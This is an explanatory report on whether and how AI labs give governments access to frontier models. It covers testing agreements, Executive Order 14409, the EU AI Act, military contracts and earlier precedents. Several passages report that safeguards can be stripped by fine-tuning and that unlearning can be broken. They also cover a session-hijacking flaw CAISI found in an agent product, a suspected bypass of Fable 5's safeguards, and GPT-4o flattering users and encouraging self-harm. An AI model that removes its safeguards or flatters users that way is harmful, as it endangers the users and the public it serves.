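# Should commercial AI labs hand over their models to governments? Precedents and open questions

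## What it means to hand over a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies, led in the US by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Since 2023 governments have increasingly asked such companies for access of their own. Some officials want to test a model before the public can use it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use it in their work, and the US government has also claimed a say in who else may have it. President Trump has spoken in favour of the government buying shares in the companies. Each of these is a handover, in which the company grants access to a model or control over it. Handovers differ a great deal in what the government receives and what the company can still do afterwards.

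### The parts of a model

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on a very long series of numbers called weights. The developer, the company that trains the model, arrives at their values by running the model on vast numbers of examples. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as the values a model has learned during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

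Weights are computer files, so they are easy to pass on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A government that received only the weights would have a working model but not everything it needed to build the next one, although the paper notes that weights can reveal some of the developer's techniques.

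Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block some requests. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers who keep their weights private usually combine several. They train the model itself to decline harmful requests. They run separate programs, called filters or classifiers, that check what goes in and what comes out. They also monitor customers and enforce a usage policy, the developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's policy ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and those limits led to its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, as Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.)

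Most customers never receive a model's weights. They use the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company, and customers get back only its answers. This arrangement gives the developer much of its practical power, because it can see what customers ask, change the model overnight and close accounts. The filters and monitoring are part of the service, so if the weights move to someone else's machines, the new holder decides whether to run any filters. Only what training has built into the weights is certain to come with them.

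### Why a copy cannot be reliably taken back

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it but could not have recalled the copies. The French company Mistral went further by releasing the weights of its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party can shut down.

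Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. External filters are easy to switch off. Removing trained refusals takes fine-tuning, which is a much shorter round of additional training on new examples. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of openly available text models to disable their safeguards. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), others have broken leading versions of this technique by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Researchers are working on safeguards that would cost almost as much to remove as the model cost to train, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model.

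All this evidence comes from weights that developers published. A government that kept one copy on guarded machines would have its own reasons to keep it secret, and it could sign a promise to delete it. But the developer would still have no reliable way to confirm the deletion or to find out whether someone had made a second copy first. Handing over one model might also expose the developer's other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open weights to find weaknesses in similar models whose weights remain private.

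### What passes to the government

The phrase "hand over" runs together what passes and the means by which the government gets it. Six different things can pass.

The most limited form of handover is sharing information about a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave briefings on the abilities of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the US Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The briefings did not in themselves give either agency the model.

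Testing access lets a government body examine a model's abilities and risks without using it for operations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internal calculations. The level matters because a tester who sees only answers has to judge the model from a small sample of possible requests, and because the safeguards on a public version can hide what the model can do.

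A contract lets the government use the model on agreed terms. Custody goes further and gives the government a working copy of the weights on machines it controls. Control over release lets officials delay a release or decide who else gets access, but it need not let the government use the model. The last kind of handover is ownership, of the model or of part of the company. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, connects the Trump administration's interest in stakes in AI companies with the 10% holding it took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

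The developer's remaining powers shrink unevenly from one kind to the next:

| What passes | What the government can then do | Can the developer refuse a request? | Watch use? | Update the model? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Read documents, ask questions | Yes | No government use to watch | Yes | Yes, but facts already told stay known |
| Testing access | Examine abilities and risks | Yes, unless testers get a version without safeguards | Depends on the terms | Yes, though earlier results may no longer apply | Yes, if the weights stayed with the developer |
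| Use under contract, on a service the developer runs | Put the model to work within the contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the contract allows |
| Use under contract, on a classified network | Put the model to work on secret matters | Only through training already in the weights | No | Only with the government's approval | Not remotely; it can stop supplying new versions |
| Custody | Run, copy and alter the model; remove safeguards | No | No | No; it can only offer a new version | No |
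| Control over release | Delay, stop or limit access by others | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a new version may need clearance | Yes, but it cannot freely restore access |
| Ownership | Vote as a shareholder, or direct everything if it owns the whole | Yes, under a small stake | Yes, under a small stake | Yes, under a small stake | Yes, under a small stake |

Use under contract has two rows because two developers describe very different arrangements with the same customer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service. OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and may terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms. It does not install models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, where a model could steer a weapon. The Pentagon may otherwise use the system for "all lawful purposes".

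Anthropic told the courts that it had much less control over Claude, its family of models, on the Pentagon's classified systems. In a declaration quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), an executive denied that the company has any back door or remote "kill switch". The executive said that staff cannot log in to change or disable the model during an operation or read what military users type, and that any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider. The Pentagon nevertheless argued that the company might "pull the plug at any time", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) summarizes its case.

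OpenAI had reason to stress its control because it was defending a new military contract to the public. Anthropic was answering a charge that it could sabotage the armed forces, which gave it reason to stress its lack of control. The technical difference is still plausible, since a developer that does not run the machines has few ways to reach them.

### By what means

A government can obtain any of these things by agreement, by pressure or by legal compulsion. OpenAI's contract is an agreement. The review under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is also by agreement on paper, since it invites developers to show certain models to the US government before release.

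Pressure means threatening a developer with some loss if it declines. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on the 27th to accept its terms or "pay a price", according to the company's legal complaint, which *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces. The Pentagon threatened either to exclude Anthropic from the defence supply chain or to force it to supply the model, so the pressure included a threat of compulsion.

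A government needs legal authority to compel a developer to provide access. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Testing access is therefore obligatory in the EU when the Office uses these powers, while access for the US government is voluntary, though developers may provide much the same access in both cases. A developer that agrees to testing can negotiate how deep the access goes, how long it lasts and what is kept secret, whereas a developer under an order has whatever protections the law provides.

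Even when a developer has signed an agreement, outsiders often find it hard to tell whether it did so freely or under pressure. RUSI points out that a company has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request if it is under a supply-chain-risk designation, a US finding that bars its products from defence contracts. Developers also have a commercial reason to agree, because giving the government early access may help them win contracts.

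### One model, three government customers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and a testing institute, an army and a cyber-defence agency all want it. Mythos Preview is close to a real example.

To find out what Mythos Preview can do, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it through exercises in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no defenders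 and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Testing access is enough for this work, so the institute doesn't need custody and the developer can keep every power in the table. The two sides are most likely to disagree over safeguards, because the testers would learn little about the danger from a version that refuses to attack anything.

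An army may want such a model to search its own networks for weaknesses, which it can do under contract. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was unclear how the agency was using the model, but other organisations were mostly scanning their own systems with it. An army may also want to break into an enemy's networks. For that work, the model's safeguards would get in the way, the developer could see the army's secret requests, and people could die if the developer withdrew the model mid-operation. The army would therefore have reason to ask for a version with fewer safeguards on a classified network, or for custody of the model.

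The cyber-defence agency wants to find flaws and get them fixed. CISA moved through several rows of the table in three months. In April 2026 it had only a briefing from Anthropic, while a Commerce Department centre was reportedly testing the model (Axios, *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By mid-June it had full access but no clear White House guidance on how to use it (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). In July it was searching government code for openings that spies or criminals could use, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). These accounts rest on unnamed sources. A hosted service may be enough for this kind of audit, if the agency is willing to let its code and the list of its flaws pass through machines that the developer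 can see.

None of the three arrangements would keep the model away from a foreign army. A government needs to control the model's release to do that, whether or not it uses the model itself.

All three customers want the same ability, which is why people call such models dual-use. In export law, the term covers technology with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models to the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and related goods. UK AISI uses the term for hacking ability that serves both attackers and defenders. When Mythos Preview finds a software flaw, the owner can fix it or an intruder can exploit it, and the search can be identical in both cases.

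### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million Pentagon contract that bars mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026).
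- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demands "any lawful use" wording in all the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- 27 February 2026: The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expires.
- 28 February 2026: OpenAI publishes the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon.
- 4 March 2026: Anthropic receives notice of its designation as a supply-chain risk, by the account that Anthropic (2026) gave the appeals court.
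- 26 March 2026: A federal court in California temporarily blocks one of two such designations, which rest on separate statutes.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to about 40 organisations.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 5 June 2026: A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff.
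- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- August 2026: The California court rules that the government retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington denies Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

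## Access for testing before release

Governments inspected technology companies' products without acquiring them long before frontier models existed. Two such arrangements show what inspectors can learn this way and what they still cannot certify.

### Precedents: Windows source code and Huawei equipment

In January 2003 Microsoft began its Government Security Program, which let national governments read the source code of Windows. Some governments worried that Windows contained backdoors for American intelligence, and Linux, a rival system whose code anyone can read, was attracting public-sector customers. Russia and NATO signed early, and China joined within weeks. Officials could read most of the code online and visit Microsoft's headquarters to question its engineers. Microsoft still owned the code and controlled any changes to it.

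The participating governments published almost nothing about what they found. Reading the source code also could not prove that the copies of Windows on a ministry's computers were built from it. To prove that, an inspector has to build the program from the source code and compare the result with the product on sale.

British inspectors faced this difficulty with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the source code. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre and published a report every year. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, led the board.

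The board's 2019 report harshly criticised Huawei's engineering. In one product the inspectors counted 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and some of those versions were years out of date. Officials did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects. But the centre could not show in general that the code it had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process did not reliably turn the same source into the same product. The board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. In 2020 American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers. British officials concluded that they could no longer assure the security of future equipment, and the government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

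Testers of AI models have a harder job than the inspectors in Banbury, because an expert can follow source code but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Testers mostly have to run the model and judge it by its behaviour. They also need to know whether the developer will release the version they tested, and with which safeguards.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The promise gave no government body a right to take part. That November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models too. Britain and the US each set up an institute to do this testing.

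The US institute signed its first written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes two weaknesses in the agreements: they did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

The institute kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Observers had expected the renamed institute to give up safety work. On 5 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

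The five companies' agreements are voluntary, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. No statute requires the tests, and CAISI cannot demand documents or delay a release. It had fewer than 200 staff to examine the work of companies with tens of thousands of researchers. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully withhold the model from CAISI and still release it.

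### What testers receive

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the official account of the 2026 agreements, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement doesn't include a standard length of access or a commitment to publish the results.

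One of the few published results concerns o1, an OpenAI model that the American and British institutes tested together before its full release in December 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and compared it with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, all public, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private. Of the challenges it rated at apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best earlier model solved 46%.

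The o1 model did better than its predecessors in one country's test and worse in the other's. The gap in the American test was only four challenges out of 40, and the two institutes used different tasks. They called their findings preliminary and said their time was limited. A test of this size can show that a model has an ability, because one success proves it. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, since a different task or a better prompt might have brought it out.

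Testing has also led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve the security of their systems after CAISI and UK AISI found problems in them, according to NIST (2025). OpenAI says CAISI discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before its release but found these flaws in the released version, which is a good reason for access to continue after launch.

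For the same programme, OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model trained without the usual refusals. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others one at a time. The inspectors in Banbury had the complete source code but could not link it to the product. The British testers in 2025 saw less of the model's inner workings but could try many more versions of it.

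### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on access to models, gave the Treasury, defense and homeland security secretaries 60 days to set up a review. The defense secretary acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. CAISI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role.

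The officials must first develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Because only hacking ability is measured, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

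The NSA director then decides whether a particular model qualifies. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need anyone's consent. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold.

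For the third step, the officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. An earlier, unsigned draft of the order allowed 90, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order places this period before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", organisations such as banks and utilities that get the model early to secure their own systems. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days, although press reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

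The order doesn't define "access", which could mean sending questions to a model on the developer's machines or receiving its weights. The framework is meant to settle the conditions, and must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, protection of intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rules on use matter especially to a developer because the NSA gathers intelligence as well as defending networks. Without a firm limit, the agency could move from testing a model to using it in operations. Secure storage also matters because, the Congressional Research Service warns, attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

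The final clause of section 3 bars reading the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other basis for a claim, such as a signed agreement.

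### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time, but declined to release the text or say when companies would begin using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

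Outsiders know the contents mostly from leaks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review reportedly covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that officials would look only at the most capable American products and exempt cheaper ones. If both reports are right, the review leaves out models with published weights, which developers cannot withdraw after release. The government would have less to negotiate over with these developers, who have no private service to restrict once the weights are public, but it would have more reason to test their models beforehand.

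Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, requested the records under freedom-of-information law and then sued for them. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". Organisations from the left and the right had already written a joint letter asking for the framework to be published, but the White House has still not published it.

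The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, and there is a sound argument for keeping those secret. If the benchmark were public, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which hacking skills the US government considers most dangerous. That argument does not extend to rules on how long the government may keep a model, who may see it and what they may do with it, which would give an attacker very little help. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

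Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller developers had a more practical complaint. They were not among the three companies that commented on the draft, and without seeing the rules they cannot plan releases around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start.

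### The order and accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump signed two documents on 29 September 2026, neither of which gave the government new access to models. One was an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the renaming as the order's purpose, and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats that day's agreement with industry as separate.

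Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the controls the companies accepted. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers that include hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will both check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

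The accord's provision for an outside auditor comes closest to testing access, but the auditor examines the company's controls and reports to its board. The government receives nothing. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility that the measures could become law.

Ten days later, on 9 October, the administration took a firmer line on information when its AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). This requirement gives officials facts about a model after something has gone wrong, but does not let them test the model beforehand.

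### The European power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives it a statutory power to access models. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU's 2026 debate about delaying parts of the Act mainly concerned its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

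The Commission acts through its AI Office, which normally starts by demanding documents. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can require access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

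The Act gives European officials the power to investigate, but it does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before release. American officials routinely receive unreleased models, so in one respect they may see more than European officials do. European officials have the advantage when a developer refuses access, because they can use their legal power to investigate.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who examines the model | Access before release | Can the examiners stop a release? |
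|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary commitments | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Yes, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No |
| UK AISI | Voluntary commitments | UK AISI | Yes, if the developer offers it | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | US agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under the order |
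| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Statute, with fines | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Not as a condition of release | Not under Article 92, though Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict or recall a model |

The EU's power under Article 92 covers only evaluation. In spring 2026 European officials also wanted to use Mythos Preview for their own cyber defence, according to The Next Web, but Article 92 would not have entitled them to do so. A government that wants to use a model still has to persuade the developer, and possibly the developer's own government.

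### Which government tests first

In early September 2026, Anthropic did not submit its newest model to UK AISI for testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described this as the company's decision and reported British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg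 the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, announced that only a set of US organisations could use it, and said it was working with the government to widen access. The company did not comment to Politico. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

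The security reason has some force, because if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies run, each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But UK AISI was already a trusted tester. It had evaluated Mythos Preview in April and worked jointly with CAISI the year before. Delaying its access also removed an independent check on the American results when the US government was publishing very little about them.

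On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again show models to the British institute before release. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them to confirm this, according to *The Straits Times*. No British or American law changed at any point; the British institute lost early access after a request from another government and may have regained it the same way.

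### Is the review voluntary?

Testing before release is legally voluntary. The executive order disclaims any licensing power, and a developer can leave its CAISI agreement at any time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, thinks this is too weak. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that he supports a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy programme. The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the current scheme if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days prove too short to find the risks.

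The events of summer 2026 make the voluntary label harder to accept. On 2 June Trump signed an order ruling out compulsory preclearance. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its most capable model. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, relying on export-control law, which the order had left untouched. RUSI reports that the dispute concerned a suspected way around the model's safeguards. Forlini writes that, in practice, the directive took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security.

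Other developers cooperated soon afterwards. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google announced that it had shown officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. Both companies may have had their own reasons, including wanting government business and help finding flaws, and OpenAI had already been submitting models to the US institute since 2024. Still, any developer deciding in July whether to join the review knew that the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) went further that month, describing the administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

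Pressure to take part can also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with wide participation could become the standard that courts, customers and investors apply to every developer. A developer that stayed out might look careless if its model caused harm, even if it had broken no rule.

None of the reporting describes a developer that refused the review and released a covered model anyway, so nobody knows what the government would do in that case. The evidence suggests that developers can refuse the review without breaking the law, but cannot count on releasing the model afterwards, because the government has other powers and has used one of them. Developers also have less say over the terms of the review than the word "voluntary" suggests. Three companies commented on the draft, and the others must accept or decline rules that they may not have seen.

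### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

Under the order, the NSA director leads the work on the benchmark and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this double role. If the agency sets the threshold badly or misreads a result, no outside expert could notice. Such an error could let a dangerous model through without review or delay a harmless one. Because the threshold and results are classified, the public would also have trouble detecting either mistake.

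The NSA also has its own interest in the results, because it uses frontier models and might want one that testing finds to be exceptionally good at hacking. Ropes & Gray notes that the home governments of developers outside the US may object if those developers submit a model to an American signals-intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing "where it can be seen and questioned".

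The NSA has a strong claim to help write the benchmark. Few civilian bodies know as much about how states break into computer systems, and a realistic test may have to draw on methods that the agency cannot disclose. These facts do less to justify letting the same official make every decision under the benchmark without review.

The Federation proposes to put an assessor between the developers and the agencies. The Pentagon would appoint some of its federally funded research centres, non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government, to do the assessments. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federal government already approves cloud services in roughly this way, with outside assessors examining a service before officials authorise it.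 The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money, but argues that the centres' existing contracts, secure buildings and technical staff would keep both manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

These centres would be independent of the developers, who do not fund them. That would improve on the usual arrangement, in which companies evaluate their own models or choose the firm that does, a practice that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises. The centres would be much less independent of the Pentagon, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake but might hesitate to say that the agency had set the threshold in the wrong place. The extra step would also have to fit within a review of at most 30 days.

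*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues for public safety benchmarks that outsiders can interpret. Jake Taylor established CAISI and now runs an AI company that could benefit from wider demand for verification. A fully public hacking benchmark would also have the weaknesses that make secrecy attractive.

The Huawei centre offers a compromise between these positions. Its inspectors examined a company's confidential code in secret, and an intelligence official led the board that oversaw them. The board still told Parliament and the network operators, in a published annual report, how much assurance the inspections gave, including when they gave little. A similar annual report on Executive Order 14409 could give the number of models reviewed, the time each review took and the number of disputed decisions, without disclosing any items from the benchmark.

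## Use under contract: the terms developers have accepted and refused

An army or ministry that wants to use a model needs a contract with the developer. They have to agree on matters that testing never raises, such as whom the government may watch with the model and which weapons it may connect to the model.

### How a government buys use of a model

The contract sets the price, the duration and the permitted uses. It normally includes the developer's usage policy, though a large customer can negotiate its own version. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its appeal against the Pentagon, says the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's policy with a special addendum for government when it began using Claude. The limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance still applied. If a customer breaches such limits, the developer has grounds to object or end the contract, but the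 limits do not themselves stop anyone from typing a prohibited request.

The network a model runs on also affects what its developer can do. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for all its staff, handles data up to Impact Level 5, the top grade for sensitive but unclassified information (DefenseScoop, 2026). Secret work runs on separate networks, which a developer may reach through another company. Claude reached military users partly through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces.

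Developers also adapt their models for government. A commercial version of Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, so Anthropic trained separate versions, called Claude Gov, that handle them more readily and have different safeguards. A developer can loosen one refusal and keep another, for example by training a model to summarise secret reports but still refuse to pick targets.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document that the Intercept, an American news site, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI says that the document the Intercept obtained was a draft, that it rejected the clause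 and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Both sides' accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but it is uncertain how close OpenAI came to accepting it.

### Precedents: Project Maven and Starlink

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. It hired Google to train software to pick out cars, buildings and people, and this software could help officers choose targets for drone strikes. In April 2018 the *New York Times* published a letter in which more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". An executive had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the employees answered that the military could easily use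 it for those tasks once Google delivered it.

Google carried on with the Maven contract and announced in June 2018 that it would not seek another. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope doubts that Google could have stopped sooner. Standard defence contracts require suppliers to keep working during a dispute, and officials check suppliers' past performance records before awarding new work. The Maven contract is not public, so Trope can only infer its terms. If the inference is right, Google had little say over Maven until the contract came up for renewal.

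Google then adopted a rule against building AI for weapons, but it kept winning defence work, including a project to find corrosion on navy ships. Other companies, including Palantir, continued Maven. Google dropped the rule in 2025.

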